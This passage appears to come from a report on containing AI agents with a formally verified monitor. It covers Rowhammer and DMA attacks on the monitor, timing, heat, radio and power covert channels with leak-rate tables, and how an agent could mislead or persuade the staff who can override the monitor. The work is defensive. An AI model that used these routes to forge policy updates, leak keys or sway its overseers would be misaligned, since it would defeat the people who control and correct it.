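Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the newer GPUs they tried, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, the kind used in NVIDIA's A100 data-centre chip. That is encouraging, but DDR5 also looked safe in 2024. Intel's *Rowhammer* draws a similar lesson from a decade of such attacks, warning that "security assumptions have a finite lifespan".

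### Devices that write to memory directly

Disks, network cards and GPUs can use *direct memory access* to read and write a computer's main memory without going through the processor. This saves the processor from copying every piece of data, but it also bypasses the mechanism that a kernel like seL4 uses to keep programs out of each other's memory. seL4's proofs therefore assume that such devices are absent or well behaved, and the seL4 project warns that the drivers controlling them need to be formally verified too.

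This assumption is hard to meet for AI agents. An agent doing machine-learning research needs to run its own programs on a GPU, and a GPU's driver is far larger than seL4. If the agent can make the GPU write to the monitor's memory, the agent can change the step counter without making a request.

The usual protection is an *IOMMU*, a circuit that limits which parts of main memory each device can access. With an IOMMU, the proof no longer has to assume that devices behave well, but it must assume that the operating system configures the IOMMU correctly and that the memory each device can access contains nothing dangerous. Many Ubuntu systems leave it off by default. Lin and colleagues' silent-error attack worked even with the IOMMU on. An IOMMU can restrict where a GPU writes, but it cannot stop the host's software from relying on corrupted data that the GPU writes to permitted memory.

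Devices can also cause Rowhammer bit flips. Dumitru and colleagues flipped bits in DDR4 memory from devices plugged into an expansion slot or a Thunderbolt port. Limiting which addresses a device may use does not by itself prevent this, because the device only needs access to a row next to the one it attacks.

### Does verifying the kernel settle much?

Some security engineers argue that verifying a kernel on unverified hardware proves very little. The circuits that connect a processor to its memory and devices have hundreds of settings, including those for the IOMMU, and kernel proofs generally leave them out. An attacker who finds a flaw there could take over a verified kernel using only software, so assuming that the hardware can be trusted excludes much more than physical attacks.

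seL4's developers reply that their list of assumptions narrows what people have to check by other means. This is convincing for the kernel's assembly code, which one person can read, but less so for "the hardware works", a short phrase that covers billions of transistors.

Even so, an unverified kernel on the same computer would be exposed to the same hardware flaws and would also have its own bugs. Designers can also use the list of assumptions to decide what to change. If they cannot show that a GPU behaves as the proof assumes, they can isolate it from the monitor so that the proof no longer depends on it.

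### Redundant and verified processors

One way to handle processor faults is to run the monitor on three processors and take a majority vote. If each processor independently got one request in a million wrong, the chance of at least two getting a given request wrong would be about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Voting replaces the assumption that every processor works with the assumptions that the processors fail independently and that the circuit counting the votes works.

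Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024), in *Trikarenos*, tested a chip of this kind with neutron and proton beams and with simulated faults. The chip correctly handled every simulated fault in its three processor cores and 99.1% of those across the whole chip, where the voting circuit, the error-correction circuits and the internal connections had no protection of their own. The researchers estimate that radiation at ground level would cause a failure less than once in a million years.

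Voting helps much less against an agent that provokes faults. All three cores in Trikarenos receive the same data, so if Rowhammer changes a step counter before they read it, they will agree on the wrong answer. Three copies of one processor also share its design mistakes. Designers could use three different processors, each with its own memory, but the agent might still be able to attack them one at a time.

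Verified processors, like the one in Kumar's demonstration, remove the assumption that the design follows the manual. They add the assumption that the tools which turn the design into a circuit work correctly. The proof covers only the design, so it does not rule out manufacturing defects in individual chips, such as those Google found. It also does not cover the external memory, where Rowhammer occurs.

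### Memory that resists Rowhammer

The most direct defence is memory that counts how often each row is used and refreshes its neighbours in time. The industry added this feature, *per-row activation counting*, to the DDR5 standard in 2024. With it, the proof no longer has to assume that programs do not access any row too often, but it must assume that the manufacturer has set the limit low enough for the weakest cells. The feature also makes memory up to 13% slower on current chips, according to *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024).

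An attacker can also trigger the extra refreshes deliberately, which in simulations cut the whole system's speed by up to 95%. The slowdown would not matter much for containment if the monitor blocks everything while it waits, but it would matter to a company that needs the agent's work. The refreshes also cause measurable delays, and *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) shows that one program can use them to learn about another. Refreshing on a fixed schedule closes this leak and slows the system by about 3.4%.

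A small monitor may not need this kind of memory. Trikarenos has 256 kilobytes of on-chip memory that stores each bit in a small circuit instead of as a leaking charge, so Rowhammer in its usual form does not apply. A monitor with a few hundred lines of code and a step counter would easily fit in that space.

### Separate hardware and the Guillotine design

A simpler answer is to put the monitor on its own computer, connected to the agent's computer by a single cable. The agent then cannot run programs on the machine that holds the monitor's data, and its GPU has no direct access to the monitor's memory. This removes the assumption that programs sharing a machine cannot interfere with each other, but adds the assumption that the code receiving messages over the cable is correct. People have found most of the bugs in verified systems in this kind of code.

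The monitor should also limit how quickly it accepts requests, since researchers have caused Rowhammer over a network. The type of GPU memory in the A6000 refreshes every row within 32 milliseconds. If the monitor's memory does the same and the monitor accepts ten short requests a second, every row gets about three refreshes between requests, which would leave the agent almost no chance to build up a disturbance.

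*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes building the separation between the AI and its monitor into the computer itself. The AI would run on "model cores" and the monitoring software on "hypervisor cores". Each group would have its own memory, and no wires would connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The hypervisor cores could pause the model, inspect its memory and cut its power. Mickens and colleagues recommend formally verifying the monitoring software. If that software failed a check while running, the machine would disconnect itself. Administrators could also cut the cables or, as a last resort, flood the data centre.

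Guillotine removes several of the assumptions discussed here, because the model and the monitor have separate processors and mostly separate memory, and the model cannot control devices itself. But people have to trust a new type of processor, the emergency switches and a program that detects misbehaviour. The design does not specify this program, and a monitor with a fixed policy could take its place.

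The model and the hypervisor still share one region of memory, where the model writes its requests and the hypervisor writes back the results. If the hypervisor checks a request to read a project file, and the request changes to name a payroll file before the hypervisor carries it out, the hypervisor would carry out a request it never checked. It can prevent this by copying each request into its own memory before checking it, and then using only the copy. Mickens and colleagues do not discuss Rowhammer, but this precaution would work whether the agent rewrote the shared request or flipped bits in it.

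GPUs are a harder problem. In Guillotine, the model sends its GPU requests to the hypervisor, which checks that each one is reasonable before using the GPU on the model's behalf. That is feasible for a fixed set of calculations, such as those that run the agent's neural network. If the agent may submit any GPU program, the hypervisor would have to distinguish programs that cause Rowhammer bit flips from ordinary research code. It would be safer to run the agent's programs on a third computer whose GPU and memory the monitor does not depend on, and to treat all output from that computer as messages from the agent.

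## Can information leave by physical routes the proof does not describe?

Information can leave a computer through the time it takes to reply, the current it draws, or the heat, sound and radio waves it gives off. Proofs about software usually omit all of these routes. Most are slow, but several can carry a cryptographic key in under a minute, so a system with a correct proof of confidentiality can still leak a short secret.

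### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. A customer who gets wrong answers can see them and complain, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

- *Storage channels* use anything that one program can change and another can check. Some are well disguised. If a system refuses to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, a program that may only read files can signal 1 by keeping the file open and 0 by closing it.
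- *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, since the amount could encode some of the customer's data.
- *Covert channels* are side effects that nobody intended to carry information. A program can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can notice the slowdown.

Later writers use "covert channel" for storage channels as well, and call routes like the slowdown *timing channels*. A mathematical model of software can include storage channels because it already describes which values each program reads and writes. It usually doesn't describe how long each step takes, let alone how warm the processor gets.

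Noise does not close a channel. Lampson pointed out that a program can get information through reliably however small its effect on the system, as long as the effect is not zero. Information theory gives the cost. Suppose a program sends ten signals a second, each a 0 or a 1, and the receiver misreads each one with probability *p*. The most that each signal can carry, on average, is

1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

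If *p* is 40%, which is not much better than guessing, this comes to 0.029 bits. A 256-bit key would then take about 15 minutes, compared with 26 seconds if the receiver made no mistakes.

### What seL4's confidentiality theorem covers

In 2013 Toby Murray, Klein and colleagues proved that seL4 keeps one compartment's information from another unless the policy allows the flow. They assumed that all programs outside the kernel are malicious, work together and know all the code. The theorem rules out storage channels through memory, processor registers and the kernel's own data.

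The proof exposed some channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability for it disappears. A compartment that gave up its own capability might therefore learn whether another compartment still held one. Designers can close this channel by keeping a spare copy of each shared capability where no program can delete it.

Heiser, Klein and Murray explain in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that seL4's verification has no concept of time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels. Klein and colleagues wrote that seL4 certainly had such channels. One arises because the kernel finishes certain operations before it switches compartments. A program that makes a request just before its turn ends can delay the next compartment's start, and the next compartment may notice the delay.

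The model can also omit storage. If someone moved seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forgot to make the kernel clear them, one program could leave data there for another. The theorem might still hold, because the model would not include those registers.

### Shared caches and speculative execution

A processor keeps recently used data in a *cache*, a small memory that is much faster than main memory. When two programs take turns on a processor, each pushes some of the other's data out of the cache. A program can time its own memory accesses and infer from the slow ones which parts of the cache the other program used. The two programs can therefore communicate even if the kernel blocks every shared file and message between them.

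*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a program that leaks information by accident and one that sends a signal on purpose. Both matter for containment, because the agent may spy on a monitor that leaks by accident or may deliberately signal to someone outside. A deliberate sender is the worst case because it can choose whatever behaviour is easiest for the receiver to detect.

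Processors also save time by guessing what a program will do next and doing it early, which is called *speculative execution*. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. In 2018 researchers published two attacks that exploit these traces, Meltdown and Spectre. *ret2spec* (2018) explains that Meltdown used a flaw in Intel processors to let an ordinary program read the kernel's data, while Spectre manipulates the processor's guesses so that it skips a safety check. Liang's *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (2025) reports that nearly every modern processor from the major manufacturers was vulnerable.

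These attacks have continued despite eight years of repairs. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zürich showed that a program in a virtual machine could read the host computer's memory at 32 bytes per second, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes per second on a chip based on the newer RISC-V design, which had a reputation for being safer. In another attack that August, one program on Cloudflare's cloud service obtained a login token from a neighbouring program at 12 bits per second, according to The Hacker News.

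The latest case is Branch Target Reuse, which the research group VUSec disclosed in September (Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*). Processors can keep a prediction about a piece of code after something else has replaced that code in memory. Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* reports that the researchers used this to read memory on Intel computers at about 8 bytes per second, and that Linux now has fixes. The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, which is a real obstacle for most criminals, but an agent with a compiler already meets this requirement.

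Publicly known flaws can also stay exploitable for years. VUSec used old processor vulnerabilities to extract a cryptographic key from a web server in a public cloud.

Updates can block particular attacks, but the underlying channel is often not a bug. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes such channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Similarly, a cache is working as designed when it speeds up some accesses and not others.

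### Heat, sound, radio and power

An agent may run on a computer with no network connection, known as an *air gap*. The computer still draws more current and gets hotter when it works harder, its wires emit weak radio waves, and its fans make noise. A program can vary all of these by changing what it computes, so they could carry information out. Buckley and colleagues exclude such channels from their work on seL4 because they generally require the receiver to be nearby.

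Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel has measured many such physical routes, using its own software on the isolated computer to send the data. In 2014 the group's AirHopper experiment sent 13 to 60 bytes per second by radio to a mobile phone up to seven metres away. In 2015 BitWhisper used heat to send 1 to 8 bits per hour between computers up to 40 centimetres apart. In 2016 Fansmitter sent up to 900 bits per hour over distances of up to eight metres by changing the speed of a fan. In 2018 PowerHammer sent data by varying the current a computer draws, at 1,000 bits per second to a receiver on its power cable and 10 bits per second to one at the building's electrical panel.

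These demonstrations were run by people who knew where the receiver was and could adjust both ends. The results show that the channels exist, but do not set an upper limit on what a better engineer could achieve.

### What a slow leak can carry

The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate. At 10 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes

256 / 10 = 25.6 seconds.

A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, is 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending it at the same rate would take 8 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 25,000 years. The table shows this calculation for the fastest rate reported for each route.

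| Route | Rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, to a neighbouring computer | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 110 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Current, at the building's electrical panel | 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
| Speculative execution, Cloudflare | 12 bits per second | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
| Speculative execution, Branch Target Reuse | 8 bytes per second | 4 seconds | 4,000 years |
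| Speculative execution, virtual machine to host | 32 bytes per second | 1 second | 1,000 years |
| Radio | 60 bytes per second | 0.5 seconds | 530 years |
| Current, at the power cable | 125 bytes per second | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| Speculative execution, RISC-V | 338 bytes per second | 0.1 seconds | 94 years |

The times for keys are best cases for the attacker, who may first have to find the key. The attack on virtual machines took about 18 minutes to obtain disk encryption keys, although reading a 32-byte key takes only one second at its measured rate. MIT News describes a separate attack on an AMD computer in which researchers needed about nine minutes to find the operating system in memory. They then read about five bytes per second and copied the file containing the system's password data in half their attempts.

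Slow channels therefore threaten short secrets far more than long ones. An agent could not send its own weights to another computer this way in any reasonable time unless it had many channels at once, and even a thousand computers, each leaking a different part of the file at 10 bits per second, would need 25 years. But if someone outside already has an encrypted copy of the weights, the agent only has to send the key.

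A stolen key can also compromise a monitor's integrity. In the earlier example, the monitor accepts a policy update if it carries the security officer's digital signature. An agent that reads the signing key from a shared machine can sign its own update, and the monitor will correctly accept it. The signing key should never be on a computer that runs the agent's programs.

How much a covert channel adds depends on what the policy already allows. A 3,000-character report carries about 20,000 bits. Sending that much through fan noise would take about 22 hours, so an agent that can already send reports gains little by using the fan to reach the same readers. But if the policy allows only one yes-or-no answer a day, a covert channel of 10 bits per second could send that much in a tenth of a second.

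A leak also needs a receiver. When the agent spies on the monitor, the agent is the receiver. When it sends information out, another device or program has to pick up the signal, such as a compromised phone in the same room or another customer's program on the same cloud computer. Another copy of the agent would be an especially good receiver, because two copies of a model might choose the same code without discussing it first. Keeping phones out of the room and other customers off the hardware can prevent leaks even if the agent finds a way to transmit.

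### Time protection

The most thorough defence against timing channels inside a computer is *time protection*, which Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, proposed and built into an experimental version of seL4. It works in four ways:

- The kernel gives each compartment its own part of the larger caches, so compartments cannot displace each other's data there.
- Whenever the processor switches compartments, the kernel resets the smaller caches and the stored guesses about what programs will do.
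- The reset may take longer after some programs than others, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next compartment.
- Each compartment uses its own copy of most of the kernel.

This approach can protect against unknown attacks as well as known ones. A new way to exploit a cache will not reveal anything about the previous compartment if the cache returns to the same state at the same time, regardless of what that compartment did. However, the kernel has to be able to reset or divide everything the compartments share. *Time Protection*, a page by the Trustworthy Systems group at UNSW Sydney, which developed this approach, states that complete protection is impossible on present hardware because ordinary Intel, AMD and Arm processors keep some state that no instruction can clear.

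Researchers at ETH Zürich designed an instruction for RISC-V processors that clears all such state. Buckley and colleagues report that it closed every known timing channel on the test processor and added 0.4% to the processor's area.

The proof is unfinished. Buckley and colleagues proved that time protection works on a computer with one processor core if the kernel touches only memory that belongs to the current compartment and the hardware meets certain requirements. Someone still has to prove that seL4's kernel touches only that memory. Liang demonstrated a method on a small part of the kernel in November 2025 and called covering all of it "a far-away goal". The team's first approach had caused more than 685 breakages in seL4's existing proofs. By September 2026 a new approach had removed the main cause, but work on even the most abstract description of the kernel was unfinished (Sison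 (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*).

At first, this proof will cover only compartments that never communicate. That is not enough for a monitor, which has to receive the agent's requests and answer them. Even one-way communication is hard to protect. If the agent writes requests into memory that the monitor reads, the monitor changes the cache by reading them, and the agent can detect this.

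Sison reports several attempts to fix this. Copying each message between separate areas of memory eliminated the leak but added 19% to 34% overhead to transfers. Reserving part of the cache for messages wastes space, and information still leaked when the team tried a lower-overhead method of clearing that part by loading other data into it. The team is now using a RISC-V chip whose shared cache the kernel can divide and clear directly.

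### Fixed schedules, separate machines and shielding

Designers can avoid much of this problem by running the monitor on its own computer, as the previous section recommended. The agent then shares no cache or processor with the monitor, so the attacks in the table that use speculative execution cannot reach the monitor's keys. The agent can still measure how long the monitor takes to reply. If the monitor looks for a payroll file before refusing access to it, a slower refusal might reveal that the file exists. The monitor can prevent this by always replying after a fixed delay that is longer than its slowest check.

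A fixed schedule also limits what the agent can convey through the timing of its output. Suppose instead that the monitor forwards each report immediately, and an outsider who cannot read the reports can see when they pass. If the agent sends one report an hour and the outsider can time it to the nearest second, the agent can choose among 3,600 moments and so convey log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8, bits per report.

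If the monitor instead forwards reports only on the hour, the outsider learns at most one bit, whether there was a report. Sending an encrypted message of the same length every hour, with or without a report inside, removes that bit too. Lampson called this principle *masking*, meaning that the customer, not the confined program, determines what goes into each channel. Most companies could tolerate the delay and wasted messages for reports, but not for an agent that responds to customers.

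Lampson's cheaper alternative was to accept a small leak and limit its rate. For keys the limit has to be extremely low. A channel that runs all year can reveal a 256-bit key at only

256 / 365 ≈ 0.7 bits per day,

and an attacker who has most of a key can guess the rest. Changing the key often is easier than making the channel that slow. A daily change would defeat the heat channel in the table, which needs 32 hours, but not any of the others.

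Shielding and filters weaken radio waves and variations in current. They cannot stop heat, because a computer that draws 1,000 watts has to give off 1,000 watts, but a large cooling system can smooth out variations in its heat output. One second of heat from that computer would warm a tonne of water by about 0.0002 °C, and an hour's heat would warm it by 0.9 °C. The agent would therefore have to signal very slowly to produce a change that anyone could easily detect.

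### Could an agent find a channel nobody has described?

Information could probably leave by physical routes that the proof does not describe. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and researchers were still finding new ones in ordinary processors in September 2026. They have also begun to automate the search. Trustworthy Systems lists a 2023 paper on AutoCC, a tool for finding covert channels in hardware that programs take turns using.

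An agent could search for channels inside a computer by running both the sender and the receiver and checking what gets through. It would have more trouble finding channels that carry signals out of the building, because without a reply it could not tell whether anyone had received them. It would have to rely on theory or on what it knew about the room.

A limit based on physics would not require a list of channels. Designers could draw an imaginary surface around the computer and measure everything that crosses it. Any signal needs energy, and a receiver has to distinguish it from random noise. For a signal of power *P* against ordinary thermal noise at temperature *T*, Shannon's formula implies a maximum rate of

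*P* / (*k* *T* ln 2) bits per second,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The limit holds for any code and any frequency at which thermal noise has this form, so a cleverer agent cannot exceed it.

Under this limit, a signal of a trillionth of a watt could in principle carry about 350 million bits per second at room temperature. To guarantee at most 10 bits per second by limiting power alone, designers would have to keep the signal below 3 × 10⁻²⁰ watts. If a 1,000-watt computer could turn all its power into a signal, shielding would have to weaken that signal by a factor of about 3 × 10²². A good shielded room weakens radio waves by a factor of around 10¹⁰.

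Real channels are much slower because programs control only a tiny part of what a computer emits, and control it imprecisely. A useful limit would therefore have to include how much and how quickly any program could vary the computer's emissions, and how much noise a receiver could not remove. Testing known programs would not establish how much the emissions could vary, since a more capable agent might write a program that varies them more. Designers could instead keep the total power constant, for instance with a device that uses whatever the computer does not, and then measure how well that device works. They would still have to do the same for sound, vibration and every cable that crosses the surface.

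## Can the agent act through the people who maintain or override the monitor?

The agent can act through the people who maintain or override the monitor if they read anything it writes, or hear about it from someone who does. The proof covers only how the monitor handles the agent's requests, so it doesn't limit what staff do to the monitor. In recent trials, AI was better than skilled humans at changing people's minds in text, although nobody has tested it on staff whose job is to refuse. Careful procedures can greatly reduce the risk, and some can keep the most important rules in force even if the agent fools every staff member.

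### Who can undo a proved monitor

Several people can end the monitor's protection by using the override powers the company gave them, without exploiting any flaw in the monitor.

| Person | Legitimate power | Possible effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Installer of updates | Replace the monitor's program | The new program has no step limit |
| Holder of the signing key | Mark an update as genuine | The monitor accepts the faulty program |
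| Editor of the policy | Change the list of folders and tools | The payroll folder becomes permitted |
| Granter of exceptions | Let one forbidden request through | The agent reads one payroll file |
| Operator | Switch the monitor off or connect the agent around it | No rule applies |

A manager who can give orders to any of these people has the same powers indirectly.

Designers can make the monitor's off switch much less dangerous by running the monitor on its own computer and connecting the agent's only cable to that computer. Switching the monitor off then disconnects the agent too. Someone who wanted to free the agent would have to rewire the machines, which is slower and easier to notice.

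Staff can also defeat a policy without any power over the monitor. If the policy lets the agent read every file in the project folder, an employee who copies a payroll file there gives the agent access to it.

### How a permitted report reaches them

Suppose the agent is studying staff absence. It sends a report explaining that its estimates are unreliable because the project files omit contract hours, which are in the payroll folder. It recommends changing the policy to allow access to that folder. The reader passes this on to a manager, who asks the policy editor to make the change, and the agent then reads everyone's salary.

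The agent has made only permitted requests, and the claim proved about the monitor is still true. The recommendation may even have been honest and sensible. The monitor cannot detect whether it was, and the policy editor is also poorly placed to judge because they heard the argument from a trusted colleague rather than from the agent.

Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, point out that the action that releases an AI may look harmless, especially to someone who does not understand why plugging something in matters. They also suggest that systems for detecting break-ins may have to censor the details of what happened. In the running example, a log of refused requests would contain file names that the agent chose, so the agent could send the security team a message by writing it into a file name, even if the policy did not allow it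 to contact them.

### The dilemma

The company could avoid all this by putting the monitor and its policy in memory that nobody can rewrite. But then it could not correct a mistake such as the "/project" rule, which would expose the payroll folder for as long as the monitor was in use. Experts overlooked the WPA2 flaw for years, so the company cannot assume it will find every such mistake before installation.

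If people can change the monitor, they can repair these mistakes, but its protection is then only as reliable as they are. Making the monitor permanent doesn't entirely remove this dependence, because people can still buy another computer and connect the agent to it. However, more people are likely to notice the purchase and installation of a computer than a quick edit to the monitor.

### Trials of AI persuasion

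*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with expert persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

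| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with the non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human message length and speed | About 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | About 13 points |

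The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or 12 when the researchers limited it. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of claims that were false and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was only 0.05.

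In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the non-political chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. This is evidence about actions as well as opinions, but giving away a few pence is very different from breaking a security rule.

Other trials also support this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. GPT-4, given personal information about the people it was trying to persuade, had 81.2% higher odds of success than a human without that information. If the human had a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 would have a 64.4% chance. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots moved opinion by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135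 for a human advocate. That comparison is less fair, because the human appeared in a video of at most a minute while the chatbots held a conversation.

### Trust in an adviser that is usually right

An agent that wants to deceive its overseers once has a reason to be helpful beforehand. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested something close to this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

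In one group, the AI argued for the right answer in the first four conversations. For 24 people in that group, it then argued for a wrong answer in the fifth, and their confidence moved towards that answer by 46 points on average. The sample was small and the participants were psychology students with nothing at stake, but the effect was large.

Across all four experiments, people followed an always-wrong AI's advice 21% of the time if they learned the right answers afterwards, and 48% of the time if they did not. Staff who approve a change to a monitor usually get no such feedback. If the change lets the agent leak something, they may never find out. In an experiment where every adviser was right at least half the time, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

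### Trials of deceptive messages

Researchers have also sent people AI-written *phishing* emails, which try to trick the recipient into clicking a link. These tests are closer to the case of a misled employee, since most workplaces tell staff not to click such links.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 people, mostly around universities. Of those who received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% both for emails by human experts and for emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so small differences are not meaningful. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

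A much larger trial found a weaker effect. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emailed about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. Generic emails got 3.9% to click, emails personalised by AI, which cost about three cents each, got 10.0%, and emails personalised by humans got 24.2%. The AI did much worse than humans, but the researchers used only models that could run on their own computers and gave them little more than web search results. They describe their figures as a lower bound.

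These click rates show why it matters how many people hold override powers. If any one of 20 employees can grant an exception, and a message misleads each of them with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one grants it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Training may not do much to stop people from falling for phishing emails. Purdue University researchers randomly assigned 12,511 employees of a US financial technology company to a video course, the course plus practical exercises, or no training. According to HeadTopics, 10.6%, 10.4% and 9.8% respectively then clicked on a test email, and the differences were not significant. In an earlier company study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), half the staff saw a voluntary training page whenever they fell for a test email. In that half, 801 people clicked at least twice, compared with 647 in the untrained half.

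### How XZ Utils changed hands

The XZ Utils case shows how someone can acquire override powers instead of persuading the people who have them. Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools. One unpaid programmer, Lasse Collin, had maintained them for years.

In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to the project. The following spring, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), Tan submitted a change and a newcomer called Jigar Kumar almost immediately started complaining that Collin was too slow. Another unknown, Dennis Ens, joined in. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Collin replied on 19 May 2022, apologising, admitting he had too little time and suggesting that Tan might take a bigger role. On 7 June Kumar wrote that nothing would progress "until there is new maintainer".

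LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the accounts applying the pressure were probably fake identities created for the purpose. The Intercept (2024) explains that Tan became co-maintainer and could then add code without anyone's approval. Tan used this power to add a *backdoor*, a hidden way into computers that run the software. An engineer discovered it in March 2024 while investigating why logins had become slightly slower.

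No proof about the old code would have prevented the attack, because Tan was entitled to replace that code. Requiring both maintainers to approve each change would have made the attack harder only if Collin had found time to read Tan's changes carefully, and the project had a second maintainer because Collin lacked time.

Whoever was behind Tan could apparently pose as several people, an advantage that a contained agent may lack. If the agent's only outlet is the report tool, staff can know that every report comes from the agent, so it cannot invent an impatient customer to support its case. But Collin had no reason to suspect a helpful volunteer, and staff may feel they have no reason to suspect an agent that has helped them for two years.

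### The AI-box role plays

People worried about AI persuasion long before any AI was good at it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, began playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who were sure they would never release one. The volunteers won if they kept the AI confined for the whole conversation, usually two hours. Yudkowsky reported winning three of five games.

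Babcock and colleagues call such role plays informal studies, and they are weak evidence in either direction. There were only five games, the volunteers selected themselves, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can examine what persuaded the volunteers who gave in. Giving in also released no actual AI. Each game tested one person deciding alone after hours of conversation, an arrangement no careful company would choose.

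### Requiring several approvals

A company can require three of five officers to approve any change that loosens the policy. If the agent misleads each officer independently with probability *p*, the chance that it gets at least three approvals is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

For *p* = 0.1 this is 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001, or about 0.009, so the rule reduces a one-in-ten risk to less than one in a hundred. But at *p* = 0.5 it fails half the time, the same as a single officer, and at *p* = 0.6 it fails 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single officer. Majority approval makes each officer's more likely response even more likely for the group, so it helps only while the agent misleads each officer less than half the time.

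The calculation also assumes that the officers make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same report, they will tend to be right or wrong together. Say that one report in ten is unusually convincing and misleads each officer with probability 0.55, while the others do so with probability 0.05. The average is still

0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1,

but the rule now fails about 6% of the time, seven times as often as before. In the extreme case, where a report fools either everyone or no one, it fails 10% of the time and the extra officers add nothing. They are more useful if they check different things. One could test whether the agent needs the payroll data, for example, while another looks for a safer way to supply it.

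Even if errors are independent, an agent that makes a new case every week would have about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. The earlier illustration put the chance of a mistake in the specification at 4%. If being able to change the monitor eliminated that risk, about five attempts on the approval rule would create an equal one. A company should therefore limit how often anyone can propose the same change, however good the new argument looks.

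Requiring all five approvals would cut the risk at *p* = 0.1 to one in 100,000, if the errors were independent. It would also block many necessary repairs. If each officer is available and willing to approve such a repair with probability 0.9, all five approve it only 59% of the time, while at least three do so 99% of the time.

### Delays

A delay gives people time to reconsider, and it defeats any argument that depends on urgency. It may also let the effect of persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that after only a month, about half the effect remained in British trials and a third in American ones. A one-week delay would probably remove only a small part of it, and none if the agent could keep sending reports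 during that week. A practical delay would also have made little difference in the XZ Utils attack, because the attacker spent more than two years winning trust.

Delays are harmful when a repair is urgent, so the company can apply them only to changes that loosen the policy. A new policy is no looser than the old one if, in every state, it permits only requests that the old one permitted. A computer can prove this for simple policies, so the company doesn't have to rely on anyone's judgement to tell which changes need a delay. One officer could then install a restriction immediately, while a new permission would need three approvals and a week's wait.

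### Approvers who never see the agent's output

The agent cannot directly persuade someone who reads nothing it writes. A company could separate the staff who use the agent's reports from the staff who control the monitor, and show the monitor staff only the exact change proposed and a colleague's reasons for it.

The separation can fail because the colleague has read the agent's reports. In the payroll example, the policy editor made the change without ever seeing the agent's words. The separation helps more if the approvers judge requests by rules written before the agent started, such as "no research project gets access to payroll data", because they then don't need to assess the agent's argument. But following these rules will sometimes lead them to refuse a worthwhile change.

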